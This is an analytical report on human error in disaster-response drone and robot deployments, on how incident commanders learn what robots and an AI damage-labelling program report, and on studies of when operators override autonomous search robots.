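The fault did not show in the drone's movement, but pilots could have noticed it in the live camera picture on their screens if they knew what that picture should look like. Murphy and colleagues consider the difference between the ground below and the horizon obvious, and fear that pilots assumed everything was working because the navigation was. That is plausible, but the fault may have been less obvious than they suggest. Manzini and colleagues, in their earlier account of the same response, put the tilt at about 45 degrees and counted two spoiled missions rather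 than three. At 45 degrees, the picture would probably still have been full of roofs and streets, and a pilot glancing at it between looks at the sky might not have noticed anything odd.

The study is also unclear about what the pilots did wrong. In one part, the error is not flying the mission again with other software, and in another it is not recognising the fault. A warning on the screen might help a pilot who never noticed the tilt, but one who noticed it and still went home needed another battery, more daylight or a clear instruction to try again.

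The table above lists no errors during autonomous flight, which seems inconsistent with the three camera tilts that pilots failed to notice. The daily totals suggest that Murphy and colleagues counted the tilts as preparation errors, perhaps because the software controlling the camera was at fault. But the camera moved after take-off, and the pilots had the rest of the flight to notice. The zero is therefore not evidence that people supervised the autonomous flights well.

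Human error caused all four losses if the pilots' failure to react counts as the cause in these three missions, but only one if the bug does. The claim that human error causes half of all failures depends on the same kind of choice, and choosing differently could make that figure much higher or lower.

The closest figure to a direct estimate of how often human error ruins a drone mission at a disaster is 12%, or four losses in 34 missions. It comes from one hurricane, and one bug caused three of the losses. Without the bug, the rate might have been one in 34, or about 3%.

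### What the mission logs cannot show

Murphy and Manzini were at the base, so they saw mainly what the squads brought back. If a pilot misread the drone in flight, then realised it and recovered, the log would probably not include it. The low count of errors during flight may therefore reflect where the observers were. Murphy and colleagues reasonably describe their total as a lower bound, but the proportions could be wrong in either direction, because data managers will find nearly every misnamed file and very few brief misunderstandings at the controls.

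The logs also do not record why people erred. Besides slips and mistakes, the study's scheme includes lapses, such as forgetting a step, and deliberate violations, such as knowingly skipping one. Telling them apart requires knowing what the person intended. In the case of the ten missing location files, some pilots may have believed the drone was saving the file, which would be a misreading of the machine. Others may not have known about the setting, or decided the file was not worth the trouble.

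The pilots were the obvious people to ask, but most came back visibly tired and wanted to eat and recharge their equipment. When the data managers asked them questions while the files were copying, pilots complained to the task force leader that this was a waste of their time.

### Why operators might err more in an emergency

Murphy's explanation for such errors starts with the difference between normal and off-normal work. Work is off-normal if the robot, the mission, the people involved, or the place where the robot or the people work is new. It is also off-normal if the responsible authority has declared an emergency, in which case people work under pressure of time and consequences even if the task is routine.

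The model then compares what the work demands with what the operator has left to give. Murphy adapts it from multiple resource theory, a psychological account of mental workload by Christopher Wickens, and divides the demands into three groups:

- **Task demands** come from what the operator has to do, such as using a new sensor or flying at night.
- **Perceptual demands** come from understanding a distant place through a camera and a display, often from an unfamiliar angle.
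- **Teamwork demands** come from working with the robot and with other people, including experts and officials looking over the operator's shoulder.

Errors become more likely as the sum of these demands approaches the operator's mental capacity. Murphy draws capacity as an outer circle, with the demands pushing outwards from the centre. In an emergency, lack of sleep, discomfort and worry also reduce that capacity. A pilot who could normally manage a mapping flight with ease might therefore get the same flight wrong after three nights of poor sleep. Murphy's slides *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments* therefore describe trying new things during an emergency as the worst case.

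Separate measurements support the claim that capacity shrinks. Texas A&M University's *Flying drones during disasters may be dangerously fatiguing* (2019) reports that researchers who tracked 16 experienced pilots after Hurricane Harvey, the eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii and Hurricane Michael found flying much more tiring than expected. Texas Climate News' *Disaster drone pilots are working hard and getting tired, research shows* (2019) puts the number of pilots at 23 and reports that after two days at Harvey, some were as fatigued as a person with a blood alcohol content of 0.05%, which is above the legal limit for airline pilots. These results make tiredness a serious candidate for a cause of errors, but they do not show that the most tired pilots made the most errors.

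### Kilauea and Hurricane Michael

Murphy tests the model on two deployments by her own centre in 2018. At Kilauea, five pilots and their crewmates made 44 flights between 14 and 19 May, 16 of them at night. They arrived jet-lagged, often had to wear respirators against volcanic gas, and worked in deafening noise.

The first night combined almost every demand in the model. The pilot had not flown that type of drone for over a month and was using a new heat-sensing camera. The landing area was small, and the power lines around it were hard to see in the dark. On the second flight, electromagnetic interference made the drone change direction at random. Murphy describes the potential for error as high, but the pilot completed the mission.

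Two nights later, the same type of drone failed to record pictures correctly on two flights of a routine mapping mission. The crew then went through every step of the setup and data transfer more carefully, and the third flight worked. Murphy presumes that the pilot or data manager had made a mistake, but concedes it could have been a software error. The crew never found the exact cause, so the incident is weak evidence for any theory of human error.

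The next day, another pilot's drone hovered instead of climbing and taking pictures. The pilot eventually found that the software still had an altitude limit from an earlier flight in the continental United States. With the correct limit, the program worked. The drone would have looked broken to someone watching, but it was following its settings. Like the robot on the landing in the stairwell example, it had stopped for a reason that nobody could see. The pilot knew at once that something was wrong, unlike the squad at Hurricane Ian whose flight went unrecorded.

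Murphy attributes both errors to lack of sleep and rest, arguing that nothing else had changed. But before the altitude limit error, the team had moved from the mainland to a volcano, where they flew to a different height, and even a well-rested pilot could forget to update the limit. Fatigue might explain why the pilot took a while to find the problem, but Murphy doesn't report how long it took or any measurement of the pilot's fatigue. The team's longest stretch of work, more than 24 hours, also began that day, so the most tiring hours probably came after the hovering.

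The work at Hurricane Michael in October was calmer. Six squads flew 80 flights in four days, mostly between early morning and sunset, on a predictable schedule. Several squads mislabelled their data, and squads did so again at Hurricane Ian four years later.

Two mapping drones also nearly collided. Squads were working in adjoining areas, and one programmed a survey area that overlapped its neighbour's. Both drones happened to reach the overlap at the same time and altitude. One squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. It is unclear whether the other squad noticed.

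This error concerned where a drone was going to fly rather than its current status. A pilot who understood their own drone perfectly could still have been in danger, because the other drone's route was in another squad's software. Comparing the two planned areas before take-off would have helped, while paying closer attention to their own screen might not have.

Murphy notes that the more experienced squad was the one that noticed, and that other drones nearby are uncommon in normal flying. In the model, these are mainly matters of skill and teamwork, which is hard to reconcile with her suggestion that the physical and mental effects of an emergency may be the main source of error. She describes the errors at Michael as minor overall and those at Kilauea as more notable, but a near midair collision seems more dangerous than a drone that hovers or a mapping flight that has to be repeated.

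### The Midas mine

Murphy's slides also include the 2007 accident at the Midas gold mine in Nevada as an example of demands exceeding an operator's capacity. They list perceptual, task and teamwork demands but don't describe the operator's mistakes.

The official investigation does not provide the missing information. MSHA's *Fatal Powered Haulage Accident*, a report by the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, describes how the ground gave way under a miner driving a loader on 19 June 2007, dropping both into a large hidden void. Murphy's centre helped in the search. Searchers lowered robots and cameras into the void and through 18 newly drilled 4-inch-wide holes, and located the loader but not the miner. Crews recovered the miner's body on 2 July by digging out the collapsed material from a lower level.

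The investigators mention no error by a robot operator, but they were looking for the cause of the accident and had little reason to study the robots. Collapsed ground had engulfed the miner, so even a skilled operator might not have been able to see him with any camera. The search was certainly difficult, but without details of a specific error, it is not evidence that difficulty caused an operator to make a mistake.

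### Could the model be wrong?

In all these cases, Murphy applied the model after she knew what had happened, which makes it very hard to find a case that would contradict it. One can attribute a tired pilot's error on a routine flight to reduced capacity, and a fresh pilot's error on a difficult flight to excessive demands. When the pilot on the first night at Kilauea succeeded under almost entirely unfavorable conditions, one can say they must have had enough capacity. The model has no units for demand or capacity, so nobody can check these explanations against a measurement.

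A proper test would require measuring pilots' fatigue and rating each mission's difficulty before take-off, predicting which flights would go wrong, and then counting errors on all of them, including the uneventful ones. The Hurricane Ian logs could support a more limited test. Murphy and colleagues suggest comparing each squad's workload with its errors over time, which might show whether errors rose fastest in the busiest squads. Peres, Murphy and Mehta, in *Best Practices to Reduce Fatigue in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Pilots*, also call for more research to inform standards and procedures.

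Some of Murphy's advice makes sense whether or not the model is correct. She recommends checklists, rest for crews and a place to practise with unfamiliar equipment before a mission. She also advises against installing new software during a response, but crews cannot always avoid it. At Hurricane Harvey, a manufacturer's mandatory update introduced a dangerous bug. After Hurricane Ian, she and her colleagues argued that software to help with settings, mission reminders and troubleshooting might be more useful than better autonomous flight.

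The easiest safeguard would be for squads to open a few of the images before leaving the site. If they had done this at Hurricane Ian, they could have found the tilted views and the missing recording while there might still have been time to fly again.

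## How does the incident commander learn what the robots are doing?

Incident commanders learn about a robot mostly from its results. In the Hurricane Ian response, the commander depended on files that data managers had already copied, checked and relabelled. Commanders can learn little about a flight from such files.

### From a request to a map

Someone first has to know what a robot could do and ask for one. Platt, in *THE USE OF ROBOTS AS A SEARCH TOOL*, reports that New York City's Office of Emergency Management directly requested the robot teams that went to the World Trade Center. The director of the robotics centre also had an understanding with a deputy chief, Ray Downey, to come if needed.

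Twenty years later, a commander could still have trouble knowing what to ask for. In July 2021, a task force from the German Rescue Robotics Center went to the flooded town of Erftstadt, a deployment Surmann, Daun and colleagues describe in *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments*. The mission commander struggled to decide whether a robot would help or only get in the way. The ground robot and the larger drone went unused, and the other drones flew largely because the task force's researchers suggested it. Commanders who had seen robots at joint exercises were more likely to call in the task force.

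On 19 May 2026, Florida State University drilled the steps that follow a request with 20 agencies and non-governmental organisations in Florida and Missouri. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which is based on the one from Hurricane Ian. The main change is that an AI program called CLARKE labels the damage, which an expert did by eye at Ian.

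| Step | What the next person gets | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The commander asks for images and the task force leader assigns a crew | An area and a type of data | The decision the images are meant to inform |
| The crew flies over the area and stitches the photos into one map | A photo map with coordinates | Time of day, flying height, trouble during the flight |
| The crew uploads the map or takes a drive to the nearest base | An image file | Any loss of detail, and flights that produced no data |
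| The data manager runs CLARKE and checks the result | A damage label for each known building and road | How certain each label is |
| The data manager sends the results to emergency managers | Spreadsheets, maps and pictures | The age of the photos, and areas nobody flew over |
| The next planning meeting uses the results | A number or a marked area | Which crew or program it came from |

The first and last rows come from Ian and the normal planning cycle, and the rest come from the exercise. The last column is partly inferred from who talks to whom. Manzini and colleagues report that the data manager knows nothing about the drone or its flight. The crews, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact with each other, and the emergency managers expect what they receive to be correct.

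A failed flight is especially easy to miss because it adds nothing to the map. The commander can't tell from an empty patch whether the crew skipped the area, lost the data or is still on its way back. The data managers at Ian could have told the commander which, because they compared the files with the commander's requests. A list with one line for each requested area, showing the time of the flight or the reason there was none, would give the commander this information.

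### AI damage labels at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Florida's emergency managers first received the program's labels in 2024, during the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the program assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

The photos took much longer to arrive. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions* that they waited about a day between hearing that a crew had collected data and being able to process it. The crews had poor connections and more urgent uses for them, so a faster program would barely shorten the delay. One map was carried to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers could not run the program on it until the crews had left.

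At Dekle Beach, the crew shrank its map to about 15 megabytes so that it would reach the emergency managers sooner. A map of another town after the same storm was about 7 gigabytes. People could still make out a partly collapsed building on the shrunken map, but each pixel now covered about 25 centimetres of ground, far coarser than the images the program had learnt from. The researchers judged the program's labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the program on the full-size map, 82.6% of the labels changed, which is consistent with 38 of the 46 buildings whose outlines they worked on there.

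Shrinking the image file made sense for people viewing it, but it made the image unusable for the program. If the researchers hadn't checked, the commander could have received a neat, coloured map on which the shrinking had changed most of the labels.

The building outlines also caused trouble. The program locates each building using outlines from an existing map, which often sit slightly to one side of the building in the photo. Moving the outlines at Dekle Beach into place changed 39.1% of the labels. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments*, a later paper by the same research group, describes this as a 39.1% loss of performance, but a changed label is not necessarily a worse one.

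The emergency managers had more practical difficulties with the results, which first came as files for mapping software. During Debby, the drone operation had access to only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. The researchers therefore added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which people could open on any computer. This was clearly an improvement, but it may have hidden some of the uncertainty in the program's labels. The earlier package included charts of the program's confidence, but a plain list of addresses doesn't distinguish uncertain labels from confident ones unless someone adds a column for confidence.

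Few people who would use the list seem likely to ask for that column. The researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, and only one question was about how well the program performed. The practitioners cared more about whether the results would fit their existing work. In tests on disasters that were not in its training data, the program had scored 0.554. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.175. The score gives equal weight to five levels of damage, including rare ones.

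Their lack of interest is understandable, because a manager cannot use an average score to decide whether to send a crew to a particular street. But it means the data manager is the last person likely to catch a bad map. Researchers inspected every result by hand at both hurricanes, and Manzini and colleagues concede that this cannot continue when the research team is unavailable.

### A third of the roads

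In the 2026 exercise, CLARKE's unchecked map marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%. In the largest urban area, it marked half of the nearly 23 kilometres of road as damaged. The main cause was again misalignment, this time between the road map and the photos, though shadows, dark tar and overhanging trees also contributed. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road labels are not ready for use in a real response.

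The error was obvious because there had been no disaster. After a real hurricane, a map showing a third of the roads as damaged would look believable, and a commander might send ambulances on long detours around roads that were open.

CLARKE did better at labeling buildings, but the exercise was an easy test. It scored 0.834 on a measure that, with one label per building, is roughly the share of correct labels. People who checked the images found damage to only 31 of the 320 buildings, so a program that called every building undamaged could have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and still consider the result acceptable. The score is weak evidence of how well CLARKE would find damaged buildings, the ones a commander needs to know about.

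Some of the building errors came from shadows in photos taken early or late in the day. Pilots could reduce these errors by flying nearer noon, if the pace of the response allowed it. But the data manager who sees the shadows usually has no contact with the pilot, so the same crew could take photos with the same problem the next morning.

Having people label the damage doesn't remove the risk. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) cites a National Academies study of the aftermath of Hurricane Laura in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Agencies were using drone images in place of ground inspections, and people mislabelled damage in the images, which led to the demolition of repairable houses. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

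Damage assessments also depend on whether the images come from a drone or a satellite. Manzini and colleagues compared damage labels from drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes and found that 29% differed, with satellite images showing less damage. Drone images are much sharper, but there were no ground inspections to show which labels were right, and flood damage may not be visible in either. A damage figure should therefore reach the commander with its source and a note of whether anyone has checked it on the ground.

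### Live video and short reports

At a building fire, the commander can watch video from a drone directly. The first fire at which New York's fire department (FDNY) used a drone was in the Bronx, where the building's roof began to fail. According to FDNY, the incident commander said afterwards that "we had a lot of great radio reports but that's only verbal", and that the drone's pictures helped him decide how to fight the fire and keep his crews safe. CBS News reports that the department's drones stream video to a commander, who uses it to decide where to send people and equipment.

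Live video removes several steps in the table. The commander will also notice at once if the picture disappears, whereas nobody may notice until evening that a survey failed to record. But video shows only what the camera is pointing at, and a commander engrossed in one side of a building may forget that nobody is watching the other.

Spoken summaries can leave out more. After the Manhattan garage collapse in 2023, the NYC Mayor's Office announced that robot teams using the robot dog's thermal camera had found that nobody else was trapped. They may well have been right, but a camera can show only that nobody is visible in the places it reaches, and searchers at the World Trade Center had repeatedly missed human remains that were in the camera images. If the teams listed the levels they had searched and the gaps the robot could not enter, the report would take a few seconds longer, but the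 commander would also know where to look next.

### What commanders do with a report

Three well-known studies of emergency crews help explain what a commander might need from such a report. None of them involved robots, so applying them here is inference.

The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fireground commanders about difficult incidents for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986). In about four-fifths of the 156 decisions they examined, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted without comparing options. Commanders would imagine carrying out the first action that came to mind, and go ahead if they saw no problem. The interviews relied on memory, which may make decisions seem smoother than they were.

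If commanders do decide this way, a robot crew helps most by reporting whatever doesn't fit the commander's view of the incident. For example, if a commander has taken a blaze for an ordinary roof fire, the drone pilot should report heat two floors below before the routine details. A false "all clear" would be particularly harmful because it would confirm the pattern the commander already had in mind.

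Karl Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) examines a wildfire at Mann Gulch, Montana, that killed 13 of 16 firefighters in 1949. Weick worked from Norman Maclean's book about the fire rather than new interviews. The crew had expected to control the fire by the next morning, but it crossed the gulch and raced uphill towards them. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. He then lit a fire in the grass ahead and called them to join him in the burnt patch, where the flames would have nothing to burn, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped over the ridge. Weick argues that the crew's shared understanding and its organisation broke down together, so a correct order made no sense to them.

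This suggests that a robot crew should give the reason along with the warning. The task force at Erftstadt did so after comparing 3D models from consecutive days and finding that the floodwater had dropped by about 40 centimetres. The water had been supporting the edge of a huge washed-out pit, and without that support the pit could collapse further. The emergency services pulled their people back 100 metres. We can't know whether they would have moved as readily without the explanation, but a warning that the edge has lost its support is much easier to act on than a changed elevation map.

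Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts's *The Incident Command System* (2001) examines how a formal command system can cope with fast-changing emergencies, using interviews, observation and documents from a large county fire department in California. Commanders there built only as much of the structure as they needed and reorganised it when it stopped fitting the incident. People switched roles, and decisions could pass to whoever had the right expertise, even someone junior. This worked partly because people kept sharing their understanding of the incident as the structure changed.

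A robot unit could join such a system without having a permanent place in it, and an expert on the building could temporarily direct the search. But each time roles change, information about what the robot is doing or will do next can get lost. An incoming commander may hear that a robot is on the third floor but not that it will start down the stairs by itself when its battery runs low.

### Where robot crews fit

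New York's fire department puts an officer between the robot and the incident commander. McNabb (2026), in *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations*, reports the roles that the department's Mike Leo described at a conference:

- The **officer** leads the team, interprets the data and reports to the incident commander.
- The **operator** controls the drone or ground robot.
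- The **observer** supports the operator and looks after safety.
- The **data specialist** handles the feeds, processing and storage.

This arrangement spares the operator from answering the commander's questions while driving, and makes one person responsible for interpreting the images for the commander. At a steam leak near Grand Central, drones and a four-legged robot located the source, so repair crews could order the right parts. But the commander depends on the officer to mention what the robot failed to see.

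Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026) says the department built its programme over 14 years. Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Drone Special Ops Units Popping Up in Fire Departments Around the Country* reports that Leo uses a command vehicle to keep the department's drones apart from other agencies' drones and helicopters. Someone doing that job after Hurricane Michael might have noticed the overlapping survey areas that nearly caused a midair collision.

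A commander using one of Los Angeles's firefighting robots probably has to treat it much like a hose crew, and know whether its water is reaching the fire and whether it could withdraw if the roof began to fail. Its cameras would show only part of this.

In the German task force's exercises, a firefighter commands the whole mission. Drone units report directly to the commander, and ground robots form a group under a second firefighter. Researchers operate the robots. Another team member gathers information from all the units on a shared display in a command vehicle. On real missions the teams are usually smaller, and a team leader deals with the emergency services.

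Surmann and colleagues credit joint exercises, held every six months, with making a later mission at a burnt apartment block in Essen more efficient, but they write that fitting robot teams into existing command structures needs more work. In their view, researchers studying awareness in robot-assisted teams have often concentrated on displays and neglected how the various levels of command use the information. Rescue competitions have not addressed this either, because they don't place robot teams within realistic command structures.

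One early attempt to study this question took place in March 2006 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, where responders and robot developers tried different ways of working together in several disaster scenarios. *Concepts of Operations for Robot-Assisted Emergency Response and Implications for Human-robot Interaction* (Scholtz, Antonishek and colleagues, 2008) analyses observations, video and questionnaires to propose guidelines and research topics. The guidelines can suggest better ways to organise a robot crew, but they don't measure how often a commander misunderstands one.

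NIST's *Urban Search and Rescue Robots Nationwide Deploy for Evaluation Exercise* announced an event at the same site on 4 to 6 April, which may have been the same one. A notice by FacilitiesNet (2006) from that week describes a four-hour mock incident planned for the final day, in which robots would work within a functioning incident command structure. Comparing the commander's beliefs about the robots with their actual status at intervals during such a drill would provide the missing measurement.

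### Who can order a robot to stop?

Neither McNabb nor Surmann and colleagues state who may order a robot to stop. Judging by the reporting lines in both organisations, the incident or mission commander can give that order through the robot team's leader. This would be quick enough for changing a plan, but perhaps not for stopping a robot that is about to back into someone.

The New York observer and the German safety officer are best placed to prevent that. In the German exercises, each robot has a safety officer. On the first floor in Essen, team members kept the ground robot in sight most of the time and were in radio contact with its operator, so they could warn the operator immediately. However, it is unclear whether a safety officer's "stop" is an order or only advice.

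A firefighter nearby has even less formal authority and can only give the operator information, though any sensible operator would stop on hearing "There's someone behind it." A clearer rule would let anyone nearby call a stop and require the team leader's approval to start again. This would cause some unnecessary stops.

The rule would also have to define "stop" for each machine. During a mission in a burnt factory hall in Berlin in 2021, one drone flew in through an opening in the roof while another hovered above to guide it. The first drone's camera could not point upwards, so it needed the second drone's view to get out. Ordering the second drone to land could have stranded the first inside. Before stopping a robot, a commander therefore needs to ask the operator whether anything else depends on it, and then say whether it should stay where it is, come back or shut down.

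## When do people override an autonomous robot, and does it help?

A person can override an autonomous robot by stopping it, sending it somewhere else, changing which area it searches first, or taking the controls and driving. Whether an override helps depends on what the robot would have done if left alone, which nobody finds out at a real disaster. Two Australian studies come closest to an answer. One repeated the same searches with and without a person's input, and the other used a simulator to continue missions after a person had stepped in.

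### Six searches, each run twice

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 search missions that lasted ten hours in total. The robots came from a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In 2021 the team had tied for the top score in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Robots in the competition searched tunnels, caves and other underground spaces for objects such as backpacks, drills and dummies representing survivors.

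The researchers compared robots with and without an operator's input in only 12 of the 16 missions. The other four were hour-long practice runs in caves, all with an operator. The operators drove robots for less than nine minutes of those four hours. Ground robots detected 14 of the 16 objects that the team found, and an operator identified the other two by studying the map. Because the operators drove so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed an operator at all.

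The test took place on an outdoor course in Brisbane with a tunnel, stairs, ramps, narrow gaps and closed doors. Two operators took part, each with about 100 hours' experience of the system. An operator first did a 30-minute run in which they could intervene at any time. They then sent the robots round the same course again, but could only check and submit the objects that the robots reported. Most runs used two tracked robots and one four-legged robot, and observers carrying emergency stops followed each robot. The course changed each day but always contained 16 objects.

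| Course and operator | Objects found with the operator's input | Objects found by the robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they counted two objects that the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes ended.

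The teams found 11 more objects with an operator's input, but seven of those came from one pair of runs. In the unaided run of that pair, an extra obstacle had narrowed a passage. One robot squeezed through, but its software then generated no further task and it did not continue. The operator, who had to sit and watch, thought a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough. An observer also had to stop a robot that had caught fencing in its tracks.

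When the robots searched the same course alone in the other operator's session, they found 14 objects in time and the remaining two just over a minute later. Neither run with an operator's input found all 16 objects on that course. Luck clearly mattered a lot, since the same software found twice as many objects in one unaided run as in the other.

The clearest benefit of having an operator was avoiding a very bad search. The worst run with an operator's input found 14 objects, compared with seven in the worst run without it. That difference would matter a great deal if the objects were people, but six pairs are too few to show how often robots alone would do so badly.

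With an operator's input, the robots travelled 9,455 metres in total against 8,324, and covered 17,714 square metres of ground against 15,937. Those are increases of about 14% and 11%. (The paper's percentages are slightly lower because they use the average of the two totals as the base.)

The safety results are much weaker evidence. Two safety events happened with an operator's input and three without, so one more fall with input would have removed the difference. The paper's rates are one event per 563 minutes of robot time with input and one per 371 without. Both seem about twice as favourable as they should be, because each condition had only about 570 minutes of robot time. One event was an observer stopping a robot on a steep ramp before it could fall, so the count depends partly on how cautious the observers were. One operator admitted leaving safety worries to the observers, but at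 a disaster there would rarely be someone walking behind every robot with a stop button.

### Why the operators stepped in

The operators in this experiment mostly guided the robots without taking direct control. They took direct control for only about two minutes of an average 30-minute run. For 70% of mission time, the robots were in directed autonomy, with the operator marking areas to search first or assigning tasks. The robots explored with no direction for another 12%.

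Operators often stepped in to save time. The robots needed time to plan, and slowed down when they strayed from their planned path. An operator with a good radio link could skip the planning and drive the robot at full speed. Operators also directed robots to places likely to contain objects, guided them through tight gaps and kept them away from dangerous ground. Sometimes they sent a second robot into an area in case the first broke down.

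Operators also intervened for reasons that had less to do with the robots. One operator said a bad mood had made them want to intervene more often. An operator who had switched to driving cited "panic" and knowing that there were objects left to find. In that run, a robot had fallen over, another was making slow progress and time was running out. Such pressure might be greater at a real disaster, where the operator would also be thinking about casualties.

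### Slower replies to the robots' reports

Intervening also took operators' attention away from what the robots had found. Robots detected their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds with an operator's input, and 3 minutes 2 seconds when they worked alone. But operators who could intervene took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a typical report and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. Operators who could not intervene took 1 minute 8 seconds to look at one and another 31 seconds to submit it.

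In the first pair of runs, help could have set out for a casualty about six minutes earlier when the robots worked alone, even though they took longer to find the survivor dummy. With an operator's input, a robot detected the dummy after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the report until almost 11 minutes into the run and submitted it at 13 minutes 50 seconds. When the robots worked alone, they took more than four minutes to detect the dummy, but the operator submitted that report at 7 minutes 44 seconds.

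One operator explained the problem: "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". The slowdown is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the experiment may exaggerate it. The unaided run always came second, so the operator had already seen the same objects in the same places and could probably recognise them faster. In the first run, operators could also correct an object's label or position before submitting it, which took time. And the team had never made fast reporting a goal.

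Robinson and colleagues suggest having operators control fewer robots or give up some of their other tasks so that they can respond faster. A second person could also check the reports, if the crew can spare one. An easier change would be to put possible survivors at the top of the operator's list, above objects such as ropes, because a casualty may not be able to wait.

### Runs where the operator made little difference

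On the third course, human input hardly changed the score. The robots covered about the same amount of ground with or without it. In the first pair of runs, they found 15 objects both times, but 11 and a half minutes sooner with the operator's input. In the run without it, the robots also had a fall and got caught on equipment. In the final pair, they found all 16 objects both times, about four minutes sooner without the operator's input.

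Robinson and colleagues conclude that robots can perform as well alone as with human help when the ground is passable and the layout predictable. That fits the results, but their hypotheses did not separate routine conditions from difficult ones before the runs, and anyone deciding whether to leave robots alone has to do that in advance. On the second course, the robots had one of their better unaided searches and by far their worst with the same layout, so looking at the layout beforehand would not have been enough to tell which conditions were difficult.

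Operators also rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. In the runs with equal scores, the added effort did not lead to more finds.

The study's evidence on trust and on how understandable the robots were comes from interviews after each run, not numerical ratings. The operators said that watching the robots work alone had increased their trust and that they expected to intervene less in future. One had thought the robots' chosen paths would leave them too little time, but the robots covered the area quickly. The same operator recommended showing newcomers an autonomous run during training.

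Despite their greater trust, operators sometimes could not work out what a robot was trying to do, even in runs where it scored as well as they had. One operator knew that the robots could get stuck outdoors because the software treated large open spaces as unexplored areas worth searching. Learning this took long experience, and a firefighter watching the same robot wander about a car park could easily conclude that it was broken.

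Both men had also worked with the system for at least two years, and at least one had helped set up the experiment. Their growing confidence is useful evidence of what experts can learn by watching, but it does not show that responders would or should learn the same lesson.

### Four tunnels and one chance to help

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* tested people with less experience. Its 27 participants were research staff and PhD students, of whom 11 were novices, 11 had intermediate experience and five were experienced users. None took part as a working responder. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four unfamiliar tunnels, using a screen that showed a map, camera pictures and status information.

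Every participant saw the same robot behaviour because the researchers had recorded it beforehand. Participants could intervene once per tunnel, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from that point to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would explore, and compared this with the area it explored when nobody intervened.

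The researchers had also chosen a failure point in each tunnel, such as a narrow passage where the robot became stuck. They counted a failure as starting once the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds. This gave everyone the same reference time, but the ten-second threshold was the scenario designer's choice. Someone who intervened after 15 seconds counted as late but may have been right to wait.

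Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who intervened closer to the failure point. Novices tended to react to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling, nearing a wall or returning to a place it had already visited. The robot had also hesitated at other places before reaching the failure point, so some novices may have mistaken a temporary delay for the real failure.

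The timing of interventions depended more on the tunnel than on the person's experience. The statistical analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as coming from 108 people, although 27 people made four each. That makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are, especially with only five experienced users.

On average, intervening earlier did not help the robot more. The robot explored significantly more after intermediate and experienced users intervened than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference, and some left the robot worse off. Most people placed the waypoint close to the robot. Experienced users directed the robot away from trouble, but the others often sent it on a detour. In one scenario, novices and intermediate users sent it into the narrow tunnel that was causing the problem.

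In the third scenario, the robot did best without help. It made good progress until late in the mission, when it chose a longer tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this choice. Many of the others had apparently already used their one intervention while the robot was doing well.

A real supervisor could try again after a bad waypoint, so allowing only one intervention probably makes mistakes look more harmful than they need to be. The limit may also have encouraged people to use their one chance. The number of cases in the analysis implies that everyone intervened in every tunnel, so there are no examples of someone correctly deciding to do nothing.

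Confidence was a poor guide to who should intervene. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, the average was 7.0 out of 10 for novices, 6.8 for experienced users and 4.2 for intermediates.

### Four outcomes of an override decision

To assess how well people judge when to override a robot, it is useful to ask whether the robot needed help, whether the person gave it and what happened next. Counting overrides cannot show how good that judgment is, because a supervisor who intervenes ten times may have rescued ten robots or interrupted ten good searches. The experiment by Robinson and colleagues and an operator's account of an earlier cave run give examples of four outcomes.

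| Outcome | Example | Why the label is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and made | An operator helped the robots past the narrowed passage on the second course | Robots searched that course well without help in another run |
| Needed and missed | An operator noticed a whole branch of the course only near the end of a run | The two objects they failed to find may have been elsewhere |
| Unneeded and harmless | An operator gave the robots a few hints and later doubted that they had been necessary | That team found 15 objects much sooner than the robots did alone, so the hints may have helped |
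| Unneeded and harmful | Operators in a cave did not trust the software, took over and made robots roll over, damaging them | The robots might have rolled over anyway |

The last column is uncertain because nobody knows what the robots would have done without the override. As the hints show, operators' opinions alone cannot settle this. Repeating the run helps, but robots do not behave identically each time. The simulator gives a better comparison because the mission is the same up to the override, although it cannot reproduce everything that might happen in a real tunnel.

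A necessary override can also go wrong, as when an operator set waypoints that sent a stuck robot into the narrow tunnel. To avoid that mistake, operators need to learn what the robot can drive through. Training them to notice trouble sooner would not help much.

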